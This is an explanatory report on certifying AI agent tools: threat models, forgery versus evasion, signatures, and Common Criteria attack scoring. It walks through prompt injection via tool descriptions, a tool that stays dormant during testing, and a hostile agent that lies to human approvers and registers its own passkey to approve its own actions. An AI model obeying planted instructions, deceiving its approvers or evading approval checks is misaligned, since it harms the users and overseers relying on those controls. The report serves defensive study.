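# Security certificates for AI agent tools: stating the threat model, separating forgery from evasion, and reporting results

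## Agent tools, and what a certificate for one consists of

A security certificate for an agent tool is a statement about one release of that tool, signed by an issuer. The issuer states which release it examined, how it did so, which properties it looked for, and what it found. Marketplaces, software companies and researchers have begun to certify tools because AI agents act through third-party software that the people who install it can rarely inspect themselves.

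A tool's security certificate can fail in two ways. In a forgery, a user's software accepts a tool as certified although the issuer never certified it. In an evasion, a harmful tool passes the issuer's examination and receives a genuine certificate. The two need different remedies, so preventing one may do nothing to prevent the other.

An AI agent, in the working description that Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) offers for want of a settled one, is a system that uses external tools to pursue goals on a user's behalf. A language model by itself only produces text. To open a file, query a database or send a message it needs an agent tool: software or instructions from outside the model that the agent can call or follow in order to act. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, describe community marketplaces with hundreds of thousands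 of packages, the major ones requiring no security review before publication. They cite an attack of February 2026 that compromised at least 1,184 packages in one marketplace, and another, throughout July, that gathered more than 1.7 million installations and collected passwords and access keys from developers' machines. (That figure counts installations, not people harmed.)

### MCP tools and skills

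The older of the two formats that matter here is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Before MCP, connecting M applications to N tools could take M × N connectors. With a common protocol, each application and each tool needs to support only that protocol. The MCP project reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when it released the current version in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

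A tool's author writes a server program, and the host, which is the program that runs the agent, connects to it. The host requests a list of available tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which formally lists the parameters the tool accepts. The host gives this information to the model. To use a tool, the model writes a call with the parameters filled in. The host passes the call to the server and adds the result to the model's working text. The Model Context Protocol specification calls this design "model-controlled" because the model itself finds tools and chooses when to call them. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call.

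A skill is a folder of instructions and supporting files for an agent. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md, which starts with a name and a description of up to 1,024 characters, followed by instructions in free text. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and templates. At startup, the agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or part of a word). It reads the full instructions after selecting the skill for a task, and opens the other files only when needed.

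An MCP tool gives the model typed operations, while a skill gives it directions, which the agent carries out using whatever powers the host has already given it. Those directions may include running a bundled script. Li and colleagues point out that the script's output then enters the model's context but its source never does, so the model cannot detect what else the code did while it ran.

Neither format makes an author's declarations binding. MCP has optional "annotations" that describe how a tool behaves, but the specification defines them as hints that hosts must distrust by default (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A skill's author can list the tools the skill may use in an experimental field. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies this field when it authorises tool use, but Anthropic's Agent SDK does not read it. A certificate needs a firmer basis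 for measuring a tool, which is a manifest, the machine-readable file in which the author declares the tool's identity, its version and the powers it needs.

### Why the text matters as well as the code

In ordinary software, a description is documentation, and a false one misleads only the people who read it. An agent's model reads tool descriptions to decide what to do next, and it can take a sentence in a description as an instruction.

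Microsoft describes a case in which a finance department's agent handles supplier invoices and uses a third-party tool to check bank details. The tool's developer changes its description but not its name or visible summary. Among what look like formatting notes, the new text tells the agent to fetch the last thirty unpaid invoices, summarise them and attach the summary to its next call, supposedly to help detect fraud. When an analyst then asks a routine question about one supplier, the agent sends the summary out with the query. Microsoft names no affected organisation, and The Hacker News (2026) reads the case as an illustration of the pattern. However, the mechanism has worked in a demonstration described in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency. Researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server, and the malicious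 server's descriptions were enough to make the agent give up messages from the trusted one.

Skills are even more exposed, because they consist mostly of instructions. A database can receive a query separately from the values that go into it, so it never runs a value as a command. Li and colleagues observe that skills have no such separation, because the model receives both the author's directions and the material the agent reads while following them as plain text. An issuer therefore has to examine and sign both the skill's text and its code.

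### Hashes and signatures

SHA-256, a hash function, computes a 256-bit number called a hash from any sequence of bytes, such as a file. The same bytes always give the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given file. Anyone who has the correct hash can therefore check whether a copy is exact without trusting the site it came from. For a release with many files, the signer can list every file with its hash and sign the whole list. NVIDIA describes this arrangement in OpenSSF Model Signing, a format it uses for AI models and later adopted for skills.

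A digital signature ties a file to the holder of a key. The signer creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. The private key turns the file's hash into a signature. With the public key, anyone can check that file and signature belong together, and without the private key nobody can feasibly produce a signature that passes. The check cannot establish whose public key it is, so the host must obtain that key in advance from a source it trusts. (Engineers also call a file that vouches for a public key a "certificate", which is a different thing from an issuer's statement about a tool.)

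A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key signed these exact bytes. If the key is the author's and nobody has stolen it, the user knows who released the tool, but still doesn't know what it does. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, the company's instructions for checking its own skills, states, "Signing does not prove a skill is safe." Nik Kale, a security engineer writing as a guest in VentureBeat, gives the example of a tool whose description tells the agent to prefer it over all alternatives. The tool has a valid signature and a recorded origin, and it passes every check on the file.

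In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) concludes that a host should treat even a signed skill as untrusted code until someone has verified its behaviour. Metere develops software that works this way, and so has an interest in the conclusion. But a signature can't show how a skill behaves, because it is computed only from bytes and a key. Similarly, an issuer's signature on a certificate proves only that the issuer made the statement, which is as reliable as the examination behind it.

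### Five steps, from submission to use

The invoice reader, version 1.4.0, is an invented example of a tool. It is an MCP server that an accounts department installs on its own machines. The agent gives it the location of a scanned invoice. The server sends the scan to an outside text-recognition service and returns the supplier, amount, due date and bank account. The tool's author declares two powers in the manifest: reading the invoice folder and connecting to that one service. The certificate's covered property, the specific behaviour it certifies, is that the tool sends data only to declared destinations.

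1. The author submits a release: the server's code, the descriptions it will give to the model, and the manifest. "Author" means whoever wrote and submitted the tool, and in the worst case that is the attacker. The issuer computes the hash of the package, which settles exactly what "version 1.4.0" refers to.

2. The issuer examines the release. For the invoice reader it might read the code and the descriptions, then run the server on sample invoices in a sandbox, a closed test environment, and record every connection. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* sets out a working version of this step. A scanner looks for security problems, a second check looks for overlap with skills already in the catalogue, and a third has agents attempt a set of tasks with and without the skill to see whether it helps. Only the scan bears on security. Reviewers then fix high-risk findings or record why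 they accept them.

3. The issuer signs the certificate. This names the release by its hash and gives the method, the covered property and the result. NVIDIA divides the same content among a scan report, a "skill card" that states ownership, intended use and known risks, and a signature over the skill's folder. The division leaves room for a mismatch. By NVIDIA's account the scan skips some of the folder, including the evaluation files, whereas the signature by default covers everything except itself. A user who takes the signature as a sign of scanning would be wrong about the skipped files.

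4. The host checks the certificate before it loads the tool. It needs the package, the certificate and the issuer's public key. Metere gives an order for such checks in a scheme where the signed manifest itself records how far someone has verified the skill. The host parses the manifest and rejects unknown fields, looks up the signer among those it trusts, and verifies the signature over the exact bytes. Next it confirms that the signer had the authority to vouch for this much and that the operator may load such a skill, and finally it registers the declared powers. Any error stops the load. Details of configuration count for a good deal here. NVIDIA's strict check fails if someone has added a file since signing, but a single option makes the verifier ignore unsigned files.

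5. The agent uses the tool. The model reads the description, calls the server and acts on what comes back. The certificate has no effect at this stage, unless the host also enforces the declared limits while the tool runs.

The invoice reader runs locally, so there is a package to hash. If a server runs on its operator's machines, the operator can change the code or the descriptions after the examination without invalidating any signature.

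### A forgery and an evasion

Suppose an attacker downloads the certified invoice reader, adds a few lines that copy every scan to their own server, and uploads the result to a marketplace as version 1.4.0 with the genuine certificate attached. The issuer's signature is still valid because the certificate is unchanged. A host that checks only the signature, name and version will load the tool. This is a forgery, because the host has accepted as certified a package that the issuer never saw. The fault lies in the fourth step, where the host should compute the hash of the package it is about to load, compare it with the hash in the certificate, and refuse to load the tool if they differ.

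In the evasion example, the attacker is the tool's author. They submit a release that counts the invoices it has processed and, after the five-hundredth, starts sending copies to a second, undeclared server. The issuer tests the release on forty invoices and sees it connect only to the text-recognition service. The issuer's reviewer reads the code but misses the counter, and the issuer signs in good faith. On the department's machines, the hash matches and the signature is valid, but the copying begins some weeks later. The fault lies in the second step, and the issuer would have to catch it there, for instance by tracing every line of code that can open a connection.

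Fixing either fault alone leaves one attack working. If the host always compares hashes, the altered copy no longer loads, but the release with the counter does, because its bytes are exactly the ones the issuer signed. If instead the issuer finds every hidden counter and the host is still careless about comparing hashes, the malicious author gets no certificate, but the altered copy still loads. Nobody submitted that copy for examination, so a better examination doesn't stop it.

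The tool's text complicates the second case. The author could leave undeclared connections out of the invoice reader's code and instead write in its description that the agent should e-mail each invoice to an "archive" address, using the mail tool it already has. This violates the covered property only if "the tool sends data" includes data that the agent sends on the tool's instructions. An issuer that records only the server's own connections has tested the narrower meaning. If the description instead told the agent to pass thirty unpaid invoices to the declared text-recognition service, much as in Microsoft's scenario, it would not violate the property on either reading. The certificate would be genuine and its statement true, but the department would still have sent out invoices that nobody asked the agent to process.

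## What the threat model must state

A threat model states in advance the attacker's abilities, knowledge and resources, and what the issuer assumes is out of the attacker's reach. Readers need this to judge the issuer's work. The issuer that passed the invoice reader with the deliberately hidden counter broke no promise if it had promised only to find careless mistakes, but its certificate was worth very little if it had promised to find malicious authors. Without a threat model, readers have to imagine an attacker, and they may imagine a stronger one than the issuer did.

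### The parts of a threat model

The threat model first states the asset, which is what the certificate protects and against which harm. The invoice reader's certificate covers where data goes, so the asset is the confidentiality of the invoices. The tool's author could also make it return a false bank account, and the department would then pay the attacker even though no data reached an undeclared server. If the issuer doesn't state the asset, a reader who sees the word "secure" may well assume that the certificate covers payments too.

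Describing the asset as "data" is usually too coarse. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) describes a signed text-recognition tool that keeps a salary sheet from an earlier call and appends it to the next invoice it sends. The destination is declared and may receive finance data, but not staff records. The tool still satisfies the property "sends data only to declared destinations". An issuer that wants to rule this out has to state which data each destination may receive.

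The issuer also has to name the attacker. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, list 23 ways to attack MCP systems and attribute seven to a tool's developer, fifteen to outsiders and one to the server. An examination aimed at developers may not cover attacks by outsiders. For example, a supplier can print instructions to the agent on an invoice, and a non-malicious invoice reader will transcribe them. Unless the issuer names the attacker, the department can't tell whether anyone examined that kind of attack.

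The entry for what the attacker controls is often the longest. For an agent tool, it can include the code, the description, the libraries the tool depends on, later updates, the documents it processes and any remote server it contacts. Suppose the issuer examines the invoice reader's own code, but the package downloads the newest version of an image library when the department installs it. Whoever controls that library can then control the tool without changing the code the issuer examined. Acharya and Gupta compared three published test suites for MCP security and found that none fully covers corrupted dependencies or tools that change after approval. An issuer that relies on such a suite and leaves this entry blank implies that it tested for more attacks than it did.

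The manifest belongs on the same list, because the author chooses the declared destinations and a malicious one can declare their own server. Aun and colleagues therefore let the attacker write the manifest, and take permissions from a policy written by the organisation using the tool. For the invoice reader, someone other than the author must vouch for the text-recognition service. Otherwise the tool could send every scan to the attacker and still satisfy its covered property.

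The threat model must also state what the attacker knows about the tests. Otherwise, a clean record may mean only that nobody has yet tried to get around them.

Resubmission gives an attacker more chances to pass and lets them learn from each rejection. An examination with a recall of 95 per cent flags 95 of every 100 harmful tools. If each harmful version has a 5 per cent chance of passing, independently of the others, an attacker who submits twenty versions has a 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent, chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who learns from each rejection should do better than that. Readers can't turn a recall figure into a risk unless the issuer also states how many attempts it allows. The limit has to apply to something hard to replace, such as a verified legal identity, because an attacker can easily create new e-mail addresses.

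*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) measured the effect of limiting attempts in a related setting, where a hostile agent repeatedly asks its owner to approve a harmful action. Without limits on requests, the attack succeeded every time against one of the simulated approvers. With limits, including a lockout after three refusals, it succeeded 45 to 60 per cent of the time, so a cap on attempts helps but does not replace a better examination.

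The attacker's budget covers money, time and skill, which older certification schemes express as a graded scale of attacker strength. The budget entry for forgery can be short, because no realistic amount of computing lets an attacker forge a signature without the private key. Evasion has no comparable limit. A programmer can write a hidden counter in an afternoon, while a patient attacker could first maintain a useful tool for a year, or buy one from its author. If the threat model doesn't state the budget, a reader can't tell whether the examination would stop a year's work or only an afternoon's.

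The issuer must then list the components it trusts, meaning those whose failure would void the guarantee. They typically include its private key and the host's checking code and operating system. A department without this list doesn't know what it has to protect, so it might let the agent write to the folder where the host keeps issuers' public keys. An attacker who took over the agent could then add a key.

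Finally, the issuer lists what is out of scope. Without that list, readers can't tell whether the issuer looked for an unmentioned problem and found nothing or never looked, and they easily assume it was covered.

### Two published models compared

Metere and Aun and colleagues agree that a signature can't vouch for behaviour. They nevertheless assume quite different attackers.

| | Metere | Aun and colleagues |
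|---|---|---|
| Asset | The operator's environment, against harmful deletions, messages, payments and database writes | Labelled data such as staff records and invoices, against disclosure |
| Attacker | A registry attacker who publishes a malicious skill; a prompt-injection attacker who plants instructions in data that a harmless skill reads; the agent itself, when it writes and registers a new skill | Whoever controls a validly signed release |
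| Control | The malicious skill, the planted data or the self-written skill | Code, manifest, start-up code, dependencies and any number of updates; possibly other tools, some inputs and any destination |
| Knowledge of the defence | Not stated | Full |
| Attempts and budget | Not stated | Unlimited updates; budget not stated |
| Trusted | The operator's signing key, the runtime (the program that loads skills) and the storage for its logs | The operating system's kernel, the program that relays the tool's requests, the data policy and the signature check |
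| Out of scope | A stolen signing key, a compromised runtime or log store, attacks on the model's weights | Harm other than disclosure, and leaks through the timing of requests |

The largest difference is in what the signature keeps out. Metere has the operator sign skills it has selected itself, while the registry attacker publishes in a registry the operator doesn't control. Aun and colleagues start from a release that has a valid signature and does its advertised job, so it passes both signature checks and ordinary functional tests. Their attacker doesn't need to forge anything and is the natural one to assume when studying evasion. A registry attacker might try either forgery or evasion.

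Metere's other adversaries bypass certificates without forgery or evasion. A prompt-injection attacker can use a harmless skill whose certificate is genuine and whose covered property holds. No issuer has examined a skill that the agent wrote for itself, so the host has to block it by refusing to load anything uncertified.

The choice of asset also limits what a good test result can show. Metere proposes checking after each run that every change to a set of watched objects matches an approved entry in the log, and that every such entry matches a change. The check compares the operation and its target but ignores the content. Across 27,000 simulated runs, it caught every fault of the four kinds that Metere injected and raised no false alarms. The salary sheet would still get through, because the tool hides it inside an approved request to an approved address. The perfect score is therefore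 no evidence that the check would catch an attacker who uses this gap, which Metere acknowledges.

Aun and colleagues can omit a budget because they rely on a proof meant to cover every signed release, provided that five stated assumptions hold. An issuer that tests samples has no such proof, so its threat model must state the number of attempts and the budget.

A narrow threat model can make results look better still. In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who can send the victim an e-mail with instructions hidden in its signature logo, but who has no access to the victim's systems. They trust the MCP layer that carries every tool call, and its key. In their tests, every attack caused a leak in the undefended system and none did in the defended one. However, their layer labels text as untrusted only if it came from a listed decoding tool or from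 input that already carried that label. If an attacker wrote an unlisted tool that decoded the logo, the layer would label its output as trusted. The result is therefore evidence of how well the defense handles attackers who send e-mails, but we can learn almost nothing from it about attackers who write tools.

### A guarantee that depends on named hypotheses

Kodathala and colleagues make the dependence on assumptions unusually explicit. They built a system for approving an agent's actions. Before the agent sends money or deletes files, a separate gateway shows the exact action on the user's phone. The phone signs a hash of the action with a passkey, a private key held on the device, and the gateway then carries out only the action it has stored. They modelled this protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches for either a proof of a property or an attack that breaks it, over an unlimited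 number of sessions. In the model the agent is hostile, and chooses every call and every word of explanation. The main proofs draw on three hypotheses:

- H1: the user decides from the trusted part of the screen and not from the agent's explanation.
- H2: enrolment is closed, so only the holder of the device can register a user's first passkey.
- H3: the page that requests the signature is honest, and shows the same action that the phone signs.

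The proof that an approval works at most once needs none of the three hypotheses. The proof that the user's device signed the executed action needs H2, and the proof that the user approved that action needs all three.

Kodathala and colleagues tested whether each hypothesis was necessary by removing them from the model one at a time. Without H2, Tamarin found attacks on four properties, including the basic property that the user's own device signed the action. The agent picks a user who has no passkey yet, registers its own passkey in that user's name, and approves its own requests. The attack works without breaking any cryptography, because the agent makes valid signatures with its own key. The working system prevents this by requiring a one-time token to register the first passkey, and the user receives that token through a channel the agent can't reach.

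Tool certificates depend on a similar assumption about the issuer's public key. An attacker who can register a key with the host under the issuer's name can sign a certificate for any tool. The threat model should therefore name the channel through which the host obtained the issuer's key, and state that neither a tool's author nor the agent can write to that channel.

A proof can't establish that its hypotheses hold in practice. Kodathala and colleagues tried out H1 on 609 pairings of a user's task with an attack, in which the agent lied about what it was doing. A simulated approver that compared the trusted screen with the task let 3 per cent of the attacks through. One that believed the agent's explanation let 54 per cent through, the same share as when the agent wrote the whole screen. The proof remains valid for that second approver but no longer applies. (These approvers are programs,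 so the figures show what happens if H1 fails, and not how often real people would make it fail.)

### Why the attacker should know the method

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system must not depend on the secrecy of its design and must remain secure if the enemy captures it. Only the key has to stay secret, and a key is much easier to replace than a design. Claude Shannon later shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system". The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* justifies it on the practical grounds that systems inevitably reach the enemy through mistakes, espionage, capture or reverse engineering.

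The case for assuming an informed attacker is, if anything, stronger for tool examinations. A useful certificate has to state the examination method, so the attacker can read it. If the attacker can download the scanner, they can run it privately and revise the tool until no warning appears. If not, they can still learn about it from rejected submissions. Aun and colleagues accordingly assume an attacker who knows their mechanism and targets it. Metere's simulated trials were an easier test in this respect, because the destructive agents received no information about the gate's policy.

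The principle doesn't carry over completely, because an examination has no key. Its closest equivalent is a secret set of test cases, which an issuer may reasonably keep if it treats the set like a key. The issuer should publish how it selects the cases, be able to replace them easily, and do so whenever they leak. For the invoice reader, the issuer would announce that it runs the server on forty invoices of certain kinds, but keep the invoices themselves secret. Otherwise a malicious author could make the tool recognise the sample suppliers and behave well whenever they appear. If the issuer tells a rejected author which invoice exposed the tool, that invoice is no longer secret and should be replaced.

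Keeping test cases secret doesn't protect against the hidden counter, because its author only needs to know that the issuer will run fewer than five hundred invoices. An issuer also shouldn't rely on keeping its detection rules secret, because rewriting them after a leak could take months. It may decline to publish the rules, but its stated result should still hold against someone who has read them.

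### A threat model for the invoice reader

For version 1.4.0, the issuer could write the following. The limits in it are as invented as the tool.

1. The asset is the content of the invoices that release 1.4.0 can read, and the harm is disclosure to any destination other than the declared text-recognition service.
2. "Sends" covers the server's own connections and anything the agent sends because the release's descriptions told it to.
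3. One attacker is the author, who controls the code, descriptions, manifest and bundled dependencies, and may include functions that stay dormant during testing.
4. Another is anyone who distributes an altered copy of the package with the genuine certificate attached.
5. Both know the examination method and the detection rules, but not the sample invoices, which the issuer replaces for every submission.
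6. An author with a verified legal identity may submit this tool three times a year, and learns only whether it passed.
7. The author can spend six months of a skilled programmer's time; neither attacker can break the hash function or the signature scheme.
8. The issuer trusts its own staff and private key, the host's checking code, and the operating system on the department's machines.
9. The department received the issuer's public key through a channel that neither attacker nor the agent can write to, and has itself approved the text-recognition service.
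10. Out of scope are false payment details in the tool's results, instructions that a supplier plants in an invoice, unnecessary data sent to the declared service, leaks through timing, and every other release.

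## How established certification schemes grade the attacker

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international standard under which governments certify the security of computer products. A laboratory evaluates the product, and a national certification body supervises the laboratory and issues the certificate. Evaluators use a points system to rate how strong an attacker must be to succeed. An issuer of tool certificates could borrow that system, but it works much better for outsiders attacking an honest developer's product than for a developer who is the attacker.

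### The Security Target

Every evaluation starts from a Security Target, a document in which the developer normally describes the product and its "security problem". The problem has three parts. Threats are what an attacker might do, and to which asset. Assumptions are conditions the evaluators take for granted about where the product will run. Organisational security policies are rules the product must follow whether or not anyone attacks it. For the invoice reader, a threat might be that the tool sends scans to an undeclared server. An assumption might be that the department's operating system works correctly, and a policy might be that the department keeps a record of every connection.

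Evaluators check that the Security Target is a sound basis for an evaluation, then test the product against it. Whoever writes the Security Target therefore decides much of what the certificate means. In March 2025 the Swedish firewall maker Clavister announced that its "latest AI-powered software" had received a Common Criteria certificate. It later clarified that the AI functions were not part of the Security Target (Clavister, 2025). The certificate was genuine, but a customer who read only the announcement could easily have thought it covered the AI functions.

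The gap between what a product does and what was evaluated can be harder to spot. In February 2026 Italy's national cybersecurity agency certified a product that can back up a single virtual machine or a whole group, but the evaluation covered only backing up a single machine (Agenzia per la Cybersicurezza Nazionale, *Commvault Platform Release CPR2025E (11.42.41)*, 2026). The product also relies for all its encryption on a library that the report places outside the evaluated product.

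### Scoring an attack

The part of an evaluation that deals with attackers is called vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) and has five levels. The levels differ in the attacker the product must resist and in how hard the evaluators look for flaws. According to Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 both assume an attacker with "Basic" attack potential. At AVA_VAN.1 the evaluators search public sources for known weaknesses, and at AVA_VAN.2 they also analyse the product's documentation for new ones. From AVA_VAN.3 they are also expected to read conference papers and university theses, and at the top two levels they must plan the whole analysis in advance.

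When the evaluators find a way to attack the product, they score the effort it takes on five factors and add up the points.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time, to find the flaw and exploit it | Up to a day 0; up to a week 1; up to a fortnight 2; up to 1 month 4; 2 months 7; 3 months 10; 4 months 13; 5 months 15; 6 months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
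| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical (known to a few individuals) 11 |
| Access, or "window of opportunity" | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke kinds 9 |

The total places the attack in a band. A product with a flaw can still pass if exploiting the flaw takes a stronger attacker than the product must resist at the chosen level.

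| Total | Attack potential needed | Levels the product can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | All five |

Common Criteria works through an example in which users log in at unguarded terminals with a number four to six digits long. No digit may repeat, and runs such as 7, 6, 5, 4 are forbidden. In the worst case the user picks four digits, which gives 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 after subtracting the 14 forbidden runs. A terminal locks after the sixth wrong guess, but the count resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes without triggering the lock. The attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average, which takes about 42 hours.

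That is more than a day and less than a week, for 1 point. Access is easy, for another. The attacker can be a layman with ordinary equipment and no inside knowledge, which adds nothing, so the table gives a total of 2. The printed example gives 1 and calls the attack too easy to count even as Basic, although the table's Basic band starts at 0. Neither slip affects the verdict, because a successful attack with either score fails every level. (An issuer that borrows the table should still consult the corrections to the 2022 edition that Common Criteria (2025) publishes.)

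The points look more exact than they are. Common Criteria describes the values as "not mathematically proven" and allows evaluators to adjust them to the technology. For smartcards, for instance, the EU has ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025). The factors also overlap, since an attacker can often replace time with expertise or better equipment. And several flaws that each score high may combine into a much easier attack, which evaluators will miss if they score each attack separately and don't consider the combination.

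### Scoring a malicious author

The scale can be used to check the threat model for the invoice reader, which allows the author six months of a skilled programmer's time. Six months scores 17 points and a proficient programmer scores 3, so this author can mount attacks rated at 20 points, which is in the High band. Only AVA_VAN.5 covers resistance to such an attacker. If an issuer wrote "six months" into its threat model but carried out an examination comparable to AVA_VAN.2, it would be promising far more than it had tested.

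The hidden counter is harder to score because the attacker is the tool's author. Writing it takes an afternoon (0 points) and a proficient programmer (3), with unlimited access and standard equipment (0 each). Planting it also takes close knowledge of the tool's code, and if only a few people have seen that code, the table adds 11 points for critical knowledge. The total of 14 would put the attack in the Moderate band. But those 11 points measure how hard it is for an outsider to learn how the product works, and the author already knows, so the realistic total is 3. For evasion, an issuer should instead score what the attacker has to find out about the examination, which also adds 0 points if the method is public.

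Common Criteria does include guidance on looking for back doors. One technique is to run all the documented functions, note which modules of the program never ran, and read those. This could expose a separate module that sends invoices to a second server, but an author could avoid this by putting the same code in a module that runs every time. The evaluators also need the source code, which the developer doesn't have to provide at the lower grades. The Italian certificate is at EAL2, the second of seven standard packages of checks, and the checks it lists as passed don't include the one for source code.

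### What the certificate promises

The Italian certificate applies only to a "specific version and release of the product", and only "in its evaluated configuration". It is "not an endorsement of the IT product" by the agency or anyone else who recognises the certificate, and it carries no warranty. According to the accompanying report, the results hold only if the Security Target's assumptions about the product's surroundings are met, and certification is "not a guarantee that no vulnerabilities exist". The report advises customers to keep checking for new vulnerabilities and, if the developer issues a security update, to ask whether anyone has evaluated it.

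Most of this legal-sounding caution is accurate, because the report also records the work behind the result. The laboratory reran all the developer's tests, added three of its own, searched for publicly known flaws and designed five attack scenarios, including guessing user names and gaining a more privileged user's powers. It found no exploitable flaw and concluded that the product resists an attacker with Basic potential.

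That conclusion is weak evidence about stronger attackers. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, from Sweden's certification body, explains that an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation does not consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. Evaluators have to report remaining flaws only if an Enhanced-Basic attacker could exploit them. The Italian report lists no such flaws, but this is not evidence about what an expert could do in three months.

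The evaluation took more than fourteen months, from December 2024 to February 2026, for one of the lower grades. An agent tool could go through many releases in that time, so an issuer of tool certificates can be as precise as these documents but would need to evaluate tools faster.

### The three levels in EU law

The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 sets up a framework for certification schemes with three assurance levels, each with its own attacker:

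- "Basic" is meant to reduce the known basic risks of incidents and attacks. The Act describes no particular attacker, and the minimum check is a review of the technical documentation. A scheme may let manufacturers assess their own products at this level.
- "Substantial" assumes attackers with limited skills and resources. Evaluators check that the product has no publicly known vulnerabilities and test whether its security functions work.
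- "High" assumes state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources, and evaluators have to try to break in.

The names are easy to confuse with the Common Criteria bands. The EU's scheme based on Common Criteria (EUCC) treats AVA_VAN.1 and 2 as "substantial" and AVA_VAN.3 to 5 as "high". A "substantial" certificate therefore means the product resists a Basic attacker on the Common Criteria scale, while a "high" one may mean it resists only an Enhanced-Basic attacker, two bands below High on that scale. At AVA_VAN.3, a product can pass with a flaw that an expert could find and exploit in three months, since that attack scores 16. A buyer has to look up the AVA_VAN level to learn which attacker "high" refers to.

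The European Commission proposed a replacement for the Act in January 2026, and it is still under negotiation. It would repeal the 2019 Act, according to the full title of the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2026). Markéta Gregorová, who leads the European Parliament's work on the proposal, told Tar (2026), in *Supply chains, certification key to EU cyber law overhaul, lead lawmaker says*, that she wanted stronger certification. The proposal was still not in force in September, according to pv magazine's *EU inverter restrictions could shift from countries to individual high-risk suppliers* (2026). Much of the public argument has concerned suppliers rather than assurance levels. In December, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security risks* (Kitson, 2026) reported that member states had apparently dropped a power to designate whole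 countries as cybersecurity risks. The 2019 Act's three assurance levels continue to apply until a new law takes effect.

### Certificates for agents and their tools

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, covers an agent together with the safeguards of the company that offers it. It calls for outside testers to attack the agent again every quarter. Frequent testing suits a product whose behaviour can change when its developer swaps the underlying model. But the accounts department can learn little from it about the invoice reader, because the testers attack the agent with the tools it has at the time. If the department adds the invoice reader afterwards, nobody has tested the two together.

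Repeating a test doesn't make its attacker stronger, because four one-day attempts a year still give the attacker only one day each time. A report of quarterly results therefore needs to state the testers' time, skill and knowledge as much as a Common Criteria report does.

NVIDIA's pipeline for skills comes closer to certifying tools, since it examines and signs each skill. It grades each finding rather than the attacker, based on how much damage the problem could do once somebody has found it. Users also need to know how much work an attacker must do to cause that damage, which the points in Common Criteria measure.

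### When AI does part of the attacker's work

AI systems that can search code for flaws and write attacks directly affect two of the five factors, time and expertise. Suppose the honest version of the invoice reader has a flaw that lets a supplier take over the server with a specially made scan, and an expert needs three months to find and exploit it. Anyone can download the tool and study it at leisure, so the other three factors add nothing. The attack scores 10 + 6 = 16, and the tool could still pass at AVA_VAN.3 with this flaw.

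Now suppose an AI system lets a merely proficient attacker do the same in a week. The score falls to 1 + 3 = 4, and the tool fails at every level, though nobody has changed a byte of it. (These figures are invented. How far AI really shortens an attack depends on the attack and on the system, and an issuer would have to measure it.)

The AI system itself may count as equipment, in which case the score depends on who can get it. Common Criteria's definition of bespoke equipment includes anything so specialised that its distribution is controlled. A model offered only to selected customers would arguably qualify, adding 7 points for a total of 11, enough for the product to pass at AVA_VAN.2. If the developer then releases the model to the public, it becomes standard equipment and the total drops back to 4. One company's decision to release a model could therefore invalidate the ratings of many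 unrelated products.

Common Criteria already notes that attackers need less expertise once somebody has written an attack tool and distributed it freely. The rating method for smartcards partly accounts for this by scoring the first discovery of an attack separately from its repetition on other cards. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, gives values for comparison in which more than four months of work scores up to 6 points for discovery and up to 10 for repetition. An attack that is slow to discover but quick to repeat therefore gets a lower difficulty score. This approach suits software tools too, because every copy of the invoice reader has the same flaws.

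Smartcards have some protection against attackers who use AI that downloadable tools lack. An attacker who needs a hundred sample cards still has to obtain them, so the attack keeps its 10 points for difficult access. When a tool's code is public, access is unlimited and standard equipment is enough, an attack scores points only for time and expertise. If AI cut the time for every such attack to a month or less, none could score more than 12 (4 for time and 8 for expertise), and any exploitable flaw would rule out AVA_VAN.3 and above. AI may even reverse which of two flaws is harder to exploit, if one took months of reading code to find and the other requires physical access to a building.

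The points can still describe the effort an attack takes when evaluators score it. Evaluators are supposed to consider the workable combination of factors that requires the least effort, so a new evaluation should account for any AI system that attackers can get, and evaluators can use the same systems to look for flaws. Older ratings are less reliable because they reflect what attackers could do at the time. An issuer that grades its attacker should therefore date the grade, state which AI systems it assumed the attacker could use, and score the known flaws again when more capable systems become available.

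## The forgery guarantee

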